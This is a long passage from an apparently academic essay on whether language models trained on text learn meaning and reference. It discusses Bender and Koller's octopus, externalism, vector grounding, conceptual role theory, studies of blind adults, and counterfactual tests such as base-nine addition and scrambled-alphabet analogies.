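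Bender and Koller think the octopus could keep up small talk, because B's replies to it follow familiar patterns. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he can't build the catapult and see how it works. He might get away with a reply such as "Cool idea, great job!", because B has often said that kind of thing. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here.

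Bender and Koller also imagine a language model trained on all the correctly written Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The training data includes the code but not what any program does when it runs. They say the model can't be expected to give the correct output of a program, because the form of the code doesn't include information about how to execute it.

The general argument can be set out as follows:

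1. Meaning relates expressions to intents, and intents concern things outside language.
2. Text contains only expressions.
3. A system can't learn a relation if it sees only one side of it.
4. So a system trained only on text can't learn meaning.

Nothing so far implies that the octopus will give a bad answer. The prediction needs another premise:

5. A system that hasn't learned meaning will fail a sufficiently sensitive test.
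6. So a system trained only on text will fail such a test.

Premise 5 turns a claim of principle into a prediction. Searle would reject it, since his Chinese room passes every test without understanding anything. In a 2020 essay, *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael points out that Bender and Koller infer the octopus's failure from its lack of meaning, not the other way around. The story is meant to show what kind of thing the octopus is missing, and Bender said in an online discussion of the paper that whether the octopus could fool A wasn't really the point.

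Even so, Koller agreed in the same discussion that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a system that had learned only from form. This prediction is hard to refute, because no matter how many tests a system passes, someone can say it will fail a later one.

### What happened to the forecast

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its replies were mostly incoherent and would not have helped someone facing a bear. GPT-2 also failed at simple arithmetic, and Bender and Koller made their general forecast more specific by arguing that no model trained purely on text could do it.

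The specific forecasts in Bender and Koller's paper turned out to be wrong almost immediately. GPT-3 appeared the same year, and when the blogger Gwern Branwen gave it several of the paper's prompts, it got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear. Language models now give usable advice about bears and sticks without coaxing.

Michael doubts that the bear advice shows much. GPT-3's training data almost certainly included park rangers' guidance on bears, and recalling it is different from inventing a weapon in an emergency. The question is also a poor test because the right advice depends on the kind of bear chasing A, which she doesn't mention. The usual advice is to play dead if a brown bear attacks but to fight back against a black bear.

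GPT-2's failure was weak evidence too. It was trained to continue web pages plausibly, and a web page that begins with someone fleeing a bear may well be a story. Michael gives the example of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. When researchers gave it "A robin is not a _____", its top suggestions included "robin" and "bird". BERT's task was to guess a likely word, not to make the sentence true, so these answers are weak evidence that it doesn't understand "not". An exact copy of a human mind, set to predict web text, would also produce many falsehoods. What a model was trained to do is therefore another auxiliary factor, and it weakens the evidence from GPT-2's mistakes just as the rangers' guidance weakens the evidence from GPT-3's success.

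Models' success at arithmetic is harder to dismiss, because a model can't have memorised every sum, and Bender and Koller had said that no model trained only on text would manage even simple ones.

### How much can text reveal?

A common explanation for the failed forecast is that the octopus had too little text. He overheard two people, whereas a language model trains on the writing of millions, who have discussed sticks, rope, leverage and bears. Bender and Koller considered the possibility of much more data and replied that people constantly form new intents, so no one could store a suitable response to each. This is a good objection to a system that only looks up stored responses, but a system that has learned separately how rope holds and how much sticks weigh might combine the two in a situation that no one has described.

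More text may explain why the forecast failed, but it doesn't refute premise 3. If text contains only one side of the relation, adding more text won't supply the other. Bender and Koller already let the octopus listen for as long as he liked, and Harnad offered his learner all of Chinese literature.

The trouble with premise 3 is that people and machines often learn about things that never appear in their data. Suppose a program receives a café's daily sales of soup and iced drinks. It could work out that there are two kinds of day, how often each occurs, and that days of the same kind tend to come in a row. It wouldn't know that people call them "cold" and "warm", but it would have learned a good deal about the weather from a list that contains only sales. Michael makes this point about statistical models with hidden states, which a learner can sometimes recover from observations alone,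 though without their names.

The Java example has a similar weakness. Programmers often include unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether other code works. For example, assertEquals(add(2, 3), 5) checks that the function "add" returns 5 when given 2 and 3. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get some information about what programs do from such tests, but thought that its developer would have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. Michael disagrees, arguing that training a model to predict what comes after "add(2, 3)," already trains it to predict what the function returns, even if nobody has equipped it to recognise tests. Researchers have since trained models on code to see what the models learn about how code runs.

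Text could still leave gaps. If programmers systematically avoid testing certain inputs, a model may be unable to tell the actual rules of Java from programmers' habits. Someone with a computer could find out by running the program on those inputs. Like the model, the octopus can't experiment, so he may mistake correlations in A's messages for causes. These gaps are a good reason to expect particular failures on unfamiliar questions, but not to expect that text will teach nothing about meaning.

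The computer scientist Anders Søgaard went further in 2023 and argued that a system can probably learn even what words refer to from text alone. People talk about the same fairly stable world, so the pattern of relations among their words resembles the one among things. The philosophical paper *Understanding AI* (2024) also holds that large amounts of text somehow mirror the world, and concludes that language models already understand language in an elementary sense.

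A map illustrates Søgaard's argument. Suppose someone has a table of the distances between twenty named towns and an unlabelled aerial photograph of them. She can usually match each name to a town, because only one arrangement fits all the distances. If the pattern is too symmetrical, however, several arrangements fit, as with four towns at the corners of a square, which allow eight. Søgaard imagines a radio that listens to talk shows and learns how similarly people use different colour words. If the radio also has a simple camera, it can match the pattern among the words to the pattern among the colours, unless the colours are so evenly spaced that several matches fit.

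He tested the idea with BERT, which had trained only on text, and a separate network that had learned to classify photographs. Each represents an item as a list of numbers. Using a few words paired with pictures, Søgaard found a matrix Ω such that

aΩ ≈ b

where a is the list of numbers for a picture and b is the list for the matching word. He then applied Ω to pictures he hadn't used. In 68 per cent of cases, the right word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059 candidates. By chance this would happen about 0.13 per cent of the time. Larger language models did better.

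This is strong evidence that text contains information about how things look, but weaker evidence that text is enough by itself, because Søgaard had to supply some pairs, which is like pointing at an apple and saying "apple". He expects the pairs to prove unnecessary, since programs can already match the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary, often with more than 85 per cent accuracy. But the method would still need the pictures, and the octopus has only the table of distances. Whether his words refer to anything before he sees the photograph depends on what reference is.

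### Who supplies the meaning?

Bender argues that the reader supplies the meaning of any impressive reply. Bender and Koller say that A alone makes sense of "Cool idea, great job!", by assuming that the sender means something and interpreting the words accordingly. Bender remarked in the online discussion that whenever people perceive words in a language they know, they also perceive meaning. ELIZA's users did this in the 1960s. In 2021 Bender and several co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, join pieces of language according to probability without any reference to meaning.

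This explanation works well for "Cool idea, great job!", which would suit almost any message from A. It works much less well if the octopus tells A to lash three sticks together and brace them against a rock, and the advice saves her life. A supplies the meaning of "lash" and "brace", but she would have done the same for instructions that got her killed, so her interpretation can't explain why the advice was good. Something in the octopus, or in the messages he learned from, has to explain that.

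Harnad would credit a model's good advice to the people who wrote the text it learned from, just as we credit a dictionary's correct definitions to the people who wrote them. This explanation is convincing when the model repeats rangers' advice. It is less convincing when the model gives good advice about a combination of objects that no writer had considered, because the model somehow worked out that answer itself.

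The claim that readers supply the meaning can also become an excuse for ignoring evidence. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on a test made of pronoun puzzles like the one about the sports car and the mail truck. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose the test, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She replied that the test would not be "the test we thought it was". She was right, because researchers later found shortcuts in the questions. But as Michael says, someone who gives this reply every time a system passes a test is no longer letting evidence count.

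Critics also object that the octopus argument is circular. Bender and Koller say that the octopus fails because he doesn't know what "coconut" refers to. But their opponents dispute whether someone could learn this from enough text, and the story gives no independent reason to think the octopus couldn't. A reader who finds the octopus's failure obvious already accepts premise 3.

What the thought experiment shows also depends on how meaning is defined. According to the summary on Harnad's blog, the philosopher Reto Gubelmann argues that meaning comes from using language within practices that have norms, and that language models can take part in such practices without any direct link to objects. Harnad replies that this describes how well a tool functions, whereas understanding a word requires the ability to detect and interact with what it stands for. The thought experiment can't settle this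 disagreement, because the octopus might understand A on Gubelmann's view if he replied well enough, but never could on Harnad's.

If no question from A could expose the octopus, Premise 5 would be false or impossible to check, and the argument would lose its forecast. The conclusion that the octopus hasn't learned meaning would still follow from Premises 1 to 3. But Bender and Koller could no longer cite bad answers as evidence for it, just as Searle can't. Their argument would depend on their definition of meaning and the claim that text shows only one side of it.

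The octopus and B would still differ. If A handed each of them a coconut and a mango, only B could say which was which. Søgaard objects that the catapult and bear examples test a speaker's experience, and many people who understand English couldn't design a coconut catapult. The same objection might apply to the coconut and mango test, since someone can understand a sentence about quinces without being able to recognise one. But this is less plausible if the octopus can't recognise anything at all, because even the person in Harnad's example who has never seen a zebra has seen horses.

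Millière and Buckner note that critics often conflate two complaints, that language models lack a link to real objects and that they have no communicative intentions of their own. The octopus illustrates the second complaint poorly. He is lonely and wants A to keep writing, so he has a reason for what he types even if he doesn't know what a coconut is.

How much understanding the octopus lacks depends on how much he would need to be shown. Michael imagines that the octopus has learned from A's messages where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and vivid to washed out, but doesn't know what the ends of those scales look like. He follows the cable to the shore, where A shows him examples of each end. He can then pick out lavender, although nobody has ever pointed out anything lavender to him. Michael concludes that the octopus learned the word partly underwater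 and partly on land. Bender herself allowed that a learner could in principle learn a great deal from a small "toe hold" outside language combined with the structure of text.

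## Whether words learned from text refer to things in the world

Michael's octopus could identify lavender only after A had shown him a few colours, but he had seen the word many times before that. Whether "lavender" already referred to the colour when he used it underwater is a separate question. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, as "Paris" picks out a city. Philosophers who largely agree about how people's words come to refer have reached opposite conclusions about machines, because they disagree about how much of a word's connection to its referent a speaker can borrow from others.

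### Conversation without reference

The philosopher Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) begins with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Putnam denied that the ant, which has never seen Churchill, has drawn a picture of him. Looking like someone is not enough to represent him. It isn't necessary either, since the printed name "Winston Churchill" represents him without looking like him.

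Putnam then imagined a version of Turing's test meant to find out whether a machine's words refer, and argued that a machine could pass it and still refer to nothing. People have habits that he called language entry rules, which take them from seeing an apple to saying there is one, and language exit rules, which take them from saying they will buy apples to buying some. His machine has no sensors or limbs, so it has neither kind of rule and only turns typed sentences into other typed sentences. Two such machines could go on fooling each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam concluded that their talk of apples no more refers to apples than the ant's line refers to Churchill.

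The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in his 1990 essay *Turing's Test* that the test leaves out evidence needed to judge whether a machine thinks. A machine that thinks has to mean something by its answers. To work out what a speaker means, Davidson held, an interpreter must be able to see which things in their shared surroundings prompt the speaker's words. He also held that the words mean nothing unless the speaker has a history of dealing with such things and with other people. An interrogator who sees only typed answers can't tell what prompts them or whether the speaker has such a history.

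Another of Putnam's thought experiments shows why a hidden history could matter. On a planet called Twin Earth, the liquid in the lakes and taps looks and tastes like water, and people call it "water", but it is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, a speaker on Earth and one on Twin Earth could have written the same sentences. One would have been writing about H₂O and the other about XYZ, and no one could have told from the text which was which.

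Anyone who accepts that meaning depends on history will find Davidson's point hard to reject, but it only limits what the test can show. Putnam's conclusion about the machine itself needs more support. His machine would keep talking about apples if apples ceased to exist, but historians also talk about Napoleon, whom they have never met. Putnam allowed that the machine has a remote link to apples through its designers, but thought this link too weak for the machine to refer to them. Historians are also linked to Napoleon through other people, so Putnam needs to explain why their link is strong enough.

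### Reference inherited from other speakers

Putnam's earlier work suggests an answer more favourable to machines. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches even though she can't recognise them. She relies on other speakers, including experts on trees, to settle what her words refer to. Philosophers call this view externalism because it makes reference depend partly on things outside the speaker's head.

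Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. They imagine ants whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke refers to Peano even though he knows of him only from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, and his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel.

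So neither knowledge nor experience can explain the difference between Luke and the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same article has also received a name whose history leads back to the man, so whether the model's "Peano" refers to him depends on whether the model belongs to the community. They don't claim to settle this, but they think a system that converses in ordinary ways looks much more like Luke than like the ants.

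They support this with the imagined case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages he composes by thought. In time he uses it competently and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably say that Izzy had joined our community of speakers and could refer to Peano. The case is a good reason to doubt that speakers must see or touch things to refer to them, but some of our confidence that Izzy refers may come from his being a person who wants to get out.

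On this view, an octopus who couldn't tell a coconut from a mango might still use the word "coconut" to refer to coconuts. A city dweller can refer to elms without being able to recognise one, so the octopus's failure to recognise a coconut wouldn't show that his word doesn't refer.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that nobody can borrow a word without intending to. Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. In his example, a man hears people talking about the emperor Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark. When he calls the aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor. If language models have no intentions, they can't meet Kripke's condition.

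Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the condition can't be very demanding, since small children use names successfully without thinking about reference or communities. They think it requires at most an implicit intention to follow other speakers' usage, and they leave open whether models have that intention. Millière and Buckner report Koch's argument that a model's design serves the same function as the intention, because training makes the model continue the usage in its data. Pepp goes further and holds that even mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

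Koch's reply works well for the aardvark, since training would discourage a model from using "Napoleon" for some private purpose, but it works less well for new names. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models can name things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture composed of keyboard characters. Nobody has used such a name before, so the model has no earlier usage to continue. They suggest crediting models with intentions if that best explains what the models do. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also finds the externalist account incomplete, because it explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses but does not adequately describe the rest of their reference.

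If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, critics can't dismiss a model's sentences as being about nothing. They can still say the model doesn't understand those sentences, since Luke refers to Peano even though he understands almost nothing about him.

### The vector grounding problem

Externalists usually ask about the words a language model prints, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) concerns the model's internal states. It applies Harnad's symbol grounding problem to vectors, the lists of numbers with which the model represents its tokens. The problem is how these vectors could be about things in the world without a human reader to interpret them.

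Researchers use "grounding" for several connections, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. A system's representation of the word "dog" has referential grounding if it connects to actual dogs. It has sensorimotor grounding if it connects to representations that come from the senses and movement, such as an image of a dog. Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry". Two speakers achieve communicative grounding when they make sure they mean the same thing by "dog". Epistemic grounding connects the word to a store of facts, as MYCIN's rules did for the names of bacteria.

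"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents, solves the problem of how words come to refer to the world. Harnad, who posed the problem, proposed sensorimotor grounding, which connects a word such as "dog" to an image inside the same system. That doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs. Relational and epistemic grounding also connect representations to other representations, and communicative grounding relies on agreement between speakers, who can agree about a word only if each already means something by it.

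Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding, drawn from the teleological accounts of Millikan and others. First, a state must carry information about the thing it represents. Second, it must have the function of carrying that information, because evolution or learning preserved it for doing so. The first condition allows long, indirect links. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others say or write, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model's links to uranium also run entirely through human writers.

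The second condition is harder for a model to meet, and Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a chatbot's later training on people's preferences. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, judging them partly for factual accuracy. A second network learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Suppose a model has an internal state that responds to diseases that dehydrate patients, and raters prefer answers that recommend fluids for them. Training may then strengthen this state because the diseases do dehydrate people, which gives the state a function that concerns patients as well as text.

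The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training could determine whether a model has content, when the earlier stage produces most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content is separate from having impressive abilities, since simple animals have states that represent things, and a complex system could produce impressive output without such states. This seems right on their theory, which makes content depend on what training selected for and not on how much it improved the model's answers.

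*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more serious difficulty. It argues that the first stage of training produces states that represent how often words occur together, and that further training makes them represent what people believe instead. Raters reward an answer when they think it is true, so where they are wrong, training favours their beliefs over the facts. If most raters believed that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, for example, training would favour a model that agreed with them. This difficulty remains even if raters are usually right about ordinary matters, so that a state that tracks their beliefs usually tracks the facts too.

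The objection is weaker when no person judges the answer. For example, when developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, the code has to work. That would give the model's states a function that concerns how programs run, but not one that concerns things like coconuts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough for a network's words to refer to things in the world. People can describe one situation in very many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière find this most plausible in narrow domains with fixed rules, such as board games. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind of grounding but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

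The account depends on a system's history, so performance alone can't establish that the account applies. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. It would give the same answers to every question, in or out of context, yet on their account its states would represent nothing, because nothing had selected them. Their account also allows a model that sometimes invents facts to have states about the world, provided training selected those states for tracking it.

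They say that none of this shows understanding. Some neurons in the brain represent the edges of objects without understanding them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. Such grounding does answer the objection that a system trained on text can't, in principle, have states about anything beyond text. But it gives no reason to think that the system understands how infection, fluid loss and treatment depend on one another.

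### Meaning as conceptual role

The arguments so far assume that reference matters a great deal to meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think it matters much less. Words like "justice" have no obvious object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" couldn't have one, but people understand both. Even "postage stamp" is hard to define by the objects it refers to. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be too small to see, or be scents that intelligent ants leave on letters. People would recognise all of these as stamps even if they had never considered them before.

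What makes something a stamp, roughly, is that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. Piantadosi and Hill take the meaning of "stamp" to lie mainly in these relations to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. It also suits physics, where "force", "mass" and "acceleration" get much of their meaning from the equation

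F = ma

which most people can use without being able to say what mass ultimately is.

If meaning consists of such relations, text is a promising place to learn it. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the writing, as physicists inferred gravity from the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that models probably have some of the meaning of many words. Because they treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, they can say that the octopus lacks the part of "coconut" that concerns what coconuts look like but has much of the rest. On this view, understanding a word is a matter of degree, and a system's failure on a question may show that it lacks one part of the meaning without showing that it lacks the others.

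The Twin Earth thought experiment is a problem for any theory of meaning that leaves out reference. Before chemistry, "water" played the same role in people's thinking on both planets but referred to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill avoid the worst of this problem by keeping reference as part of some roles, but a model trained on text would then need some other way to acquire that part.

A more direct objection is that text-only models don't meet the original theory's requirements. Millière and Buckner note that Ned Block's version of conceptual role included links from the senses and to behaviour, which these models don't have in any straightforward sense. They also doubt whether learning which words tend to go together amounts to drawing inferences, since inferences, unlike correlations, can be justified or unjustified. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)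 adds that the theory presupposes non-linguistic representations, which models initially lack, but grants that training on text can give them internal states that track parts of the world.

These objections leave Piantadosi and Hill with a weaker claim than their title suggests. They can still claim that text can teach much about how concepts relate to one another, which researchers can test. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar proposal by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who wants to study models directly to settle whether they have what grounding is supposed to provide.

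### Knowing what something looks like without seeing it

People who have been blind from birth show how much someone can learn about appearances without seeing. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny compared 20 such adults with two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. They also picked out the animal with the odd shape from a set, and chose which texture an animal had.

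The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though imperfectly, on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they had learned about animals mainly by remembering remarks such as "elephants are grey". Their mistakes suggested that they were instead working out what animals look like from what kind of animal each one was and where it lived. For example, they tended to give bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Colour is probably harder to work out this way, because closely related animals often differ in colour.

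A blind adult who puts elephants in the wrong colour pile still understands the word "elephant", since she knows what elephants are and how they live. It is less obvious whether she understands colour words. Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) found in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. So the blind participants knew less about which things are which colour, but understood quite well why things have the colours they do.

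Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour words, each with the three numbers a computer screen uses to display that colour, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. When asked for the numbers for other colour words, GPT-3 did well. It had apparently learned from text how colours are arranged and, much like Michael's octopus on the shore, needed only a few examples to connect that arrangement to the numbers.

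Marjieh and colleagues, in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), used six sets of human judgements about how similar two things seem, covering pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre. They asked GPT models to judge the same pairs from written descriptions, such as the codes for two colours. The models' judgements correlated significantly with people's in all six sets.

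Marjieh and colleagues arranged the colours by how similar the models judged them to be, and got the familiar colour wheel. Red and violet are neighbours on the wheel, although their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the visible range, so a model that only compared wavelengths would have produced a line. The models may have learned this from descriptions of colour wheels, which are common in print. If so, the result is poor evidence that models experience colour, but it still shows that text contains this information and that models can use it.

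In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu and colleagues (2025) found clearer gaps between models and people. They compared the two on about 4,442 words, using two sets of ratings by 829 and 3,500 people. The ratings covered non-sensorimotor features, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, as well as how strongly people experience the thing through each sense and how much they use body parts, such as the hands or feet, to interact with it. The models were most like people on the non-sensorimotor ratings, less so on the senses, and least on bodily action.

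These results are compatible with those of Marjieh and colleagues because the two studies asked for different things. Someone can know that red looks more like orange than green without knowing how much experiencing a rose involves the hands. Writers also compare colours fairly often but seldom mention the muscles they use to pick a flower.

Not every such gap is a failure to understand a word. People's ratings reflect their own bodies, so someone who has never been able to walk might rate "stairs" differently from most people and still understand the word perfectly well. The gap matters more for "lavender" or "tickle", because much of what people know about these things is how they look or feel. A model could know that lavender is a pale purple and that people laugh when tickled, but not know how the color looks or how tickling feels, which speakers usually learn first.

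The comparison with blind people offers only a limited defence of text-only models, however, because blind people can still touch a cat, hear it and pick it up. Their success without sight doesn't show that a system could succeed without any senses. Izzy is closer to a model's situation, but he is imaginary, so no one can test him.

### Images, tools and robots

Many current models accept images, and some control robots, so they have something like the entry and exit rules that Putnam's machine lacked. His argument therefore doesn't apply to them as it stands. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, image input makes less difference, because a model's word "elm" may have referred to elms even without it, and images only help the model identify one.

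Training on images seems to change what models know. Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training gave vision-related ratings that were more like people's. But Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4, which was trained on both images and text, did not necessarily improve on visual judgements in particular. Image training may therefore help more with some kinds of visual knowledge than with others.

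Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Their example is CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions by bringing the vectors for matching pairs closer together and pushing mismatched ones apart. This training gives CLIP a limited kind of sensorimotor grounding by connecting words to pictures, but they doubt that it gives any of CLIP's states the function of tracking the things in the pictures. This is surprising because CLIP is much better placed than the octopus to tell a coconut from a mango. Anyone who thinks recognising things is a large part of understanding their names will take this result as a reason to doubt the theory.

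They draw a similar distinction between robots. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps, and a separate system carries them out. The language model's weights stay the same whether or not the robot succeeds, so the model's states gain no new function from having a body. RT-2 and OpenVLA were trained further to connect images and instructions to movements. If a state helps such a system grip a cup, training can preserve that state because it carries information about where the cup is.

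In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting systems have shifted towards this second kind. They mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which learn from images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements. It is much harder to argue that training these systems selects only for patterns in text. The raters' false beliefs also matter less, because a cup falls if the robot misjudges the cup's position.

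Even this would not persuade some critics. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a model of the world, however rich, is "a representation without a practice", and that its significance depends entirely on what people make of it. On that view, a robot that handled cups without error would be no closer to meaning anything by "cup". Like Searle's argument, this denies in principle that the robot could mean anything, so no improvement in the robot could count against it.

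Tools such as clocks and search engines help with words whose reference a language community can't fix. Other speakers can fix what "Peano" refers to, but not which moment "now" refers to, because that changes with each use. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, the program that runs it, or the whole system, tools included, while it is running. For "It is 12:42", the whole system seems the best candidate, because the model can't track the time without the clock.

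## Tests with changed rules and unfamiliar problems

A system can answer "What time is it?" by copying a clock, so a tester who wants to know whether it understands hours and minutes could change the rules. For example, the tester could say that clocks have only ten hours, with one o'clock coming straight after ten, and ask when a train arrives if it leaves at nine and takes three hours. Someone who understands clocks counts ten, one, two and answers two o'clock, while someone who has only memorised typical timetable sums may answer twelve.

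Tests of this kind measure the same skill but change the wording or the rules, so that memorised answers no longer work. If a system still does well, memorised answers can't fully explain its earlier success. If it does badly, either the earlier success depended on familiar material or the change made the task harder in some other way. Most disputes about these tests are over how to explain a drop in performance.

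### The Winograd schemas

In 2012 the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern tried to write questions that a system couldn't answer from familiar text. They named them Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. Melanie Mitchell's 2021 column in Quanta Magazine gives the example "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full", where "it" refers to the cup. If "full" is replaced with "empty", "it" refers to the bottle. Because only one word changes, a program has to work out what pouring does to each container. The three researchers wrote a few hundred such pairs and believed they were "Google-proof".

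The best program in a 2016 competition got 58 per cent right, hardly better than guessing. GPT-3 got nearly 90 per cent in 2020, and models with extra training on such tasks soon reached about 97 per cent on one set, roughly the human level. By then researchers had found that many of the questions could be answered using shortcuts, such as the association between sports cars and speed. A group at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence therefore collected a new set of 44,000 sentences, called WinoGrande, and discarded those that a fairly simple program could solve. The sentence about glow sticks and jars comes from this set. Models did much worse on it at first, but within two years the best got close to 90 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people. These models were much less accurate when they had to get both sentences of a pair right.

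Mitchell denied that these scores showed humanlike understanding, for two reasons. Models could use shortcuts, which better questions could in principle remove. She also thought that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that a machine exposed only to language could not gain that understanding. Someone who accepts the second reason would not be convinced that a text-only model understands language even if it did well on better schemas. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell says she never would have dreamed that training on human language and images could take AI this far.

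### Adding in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, left the questions much as they were and changed the rules. They describe a task as a function f_w that takes a question and returns an answer, where w stands for the conditions the task assumes. Addition normally assumes base ten. Changing only w gives

f_base 10(35, 46) = 81

f_base 9(35, 46) = 82

In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column carries at nine. Five and six make eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1. Three, four and the carried one make 8. Children learn the same procedure for base ten, except that they carry at ten. A system that has learned the procedure in a general form should be able to carry at nine instead.

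Wu and colleagues gave four language models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of several bases. GPT-4, the strongest, got every sum right in base ten and 23.4 per cent right in base nine. The errors might have come from misinterpreting "base nine", so the researchers also asked it for the number after a given one. In base nine, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 answered 90 per cent of these questions correctly, so it could usually count in base nine even though it couldn't reliably add in it.

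GPT-4 got 82.3 per cent of sums right in base eight and 63 per cent in base sixteen, but only 38.4 per cent in base eleven. Nine and eleven are closer to ten, but programmers often use eight and sixteen, so text about them is more common. This is good evidence that GPT-4's skill at a particular kind of sum depended partly on how often that kind of sum appeared in its training text.

But 23.4 per cent also understates what GPT-4 could do. When Wu and colleagues asked it to work step by step, it got 38.6 per cent of the base-nine sums right, and when they added sixteen worked examples to the prompt, it got 88.4 per cent. The examples may have taught GPT-4 a new method or only prompted it to use one it already had. Either way, it could then apply the method to new sums, which a system with only memorised answers couldn't do.

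The other ten tasks produced drops of very different sizes. In one, GPT-4 had to decide whether a four-move chess opening was legal. It was right 87.8 per cent of the time with the usual starting position and 53.6 per cent with the knights and bishops swapped, where guessing would give 50. Yet it could always state where the swapped pieces started. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense, its accuracy dropped less, from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent. In one case accuracy rose slightly, when PaLM-2, a Google model, placed objects on a map with every compass direction reversed.

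Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability and also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. They add that reasoning and reciting can go together, since the models and problems with the best results under the usual rules mostly had the best results under the changed rules too. Their conclusion is more convincing than treating each drop in performance as proof that a model was only reciting.

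The models are harder to compare with people, because Wu and colleagues didn't test any. They suppose that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time. That is probably true of base nine, though many adults would be slow and make mistakes. Wu and colleagues also admit that they couldn't always make the two versions equally difficult. A musician asked for the seventh note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes an extra step.

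### The scrambled alphabet

A longer dispute concerns letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced as a simple way to study how people make analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter was replaced by the next one in the alphabet.

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates many analogy problems. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types, and the researchers concluded that it had learned to reason by analogy without direct training.

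The ordinary alphabet appears in an enormous amount of text, however, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore told it to use a made-up order:

x y l k w b f z t n j r q

followed by

a h v g m u o p d i c s e

Suppose that in this alphabet q a h v changes to q a h m. What should k w b f change to? Only the last letter changes, moving two places from v (16th in the new order) to m (18th). The letter two places after f (7th) is t, so the answer is k w b t.

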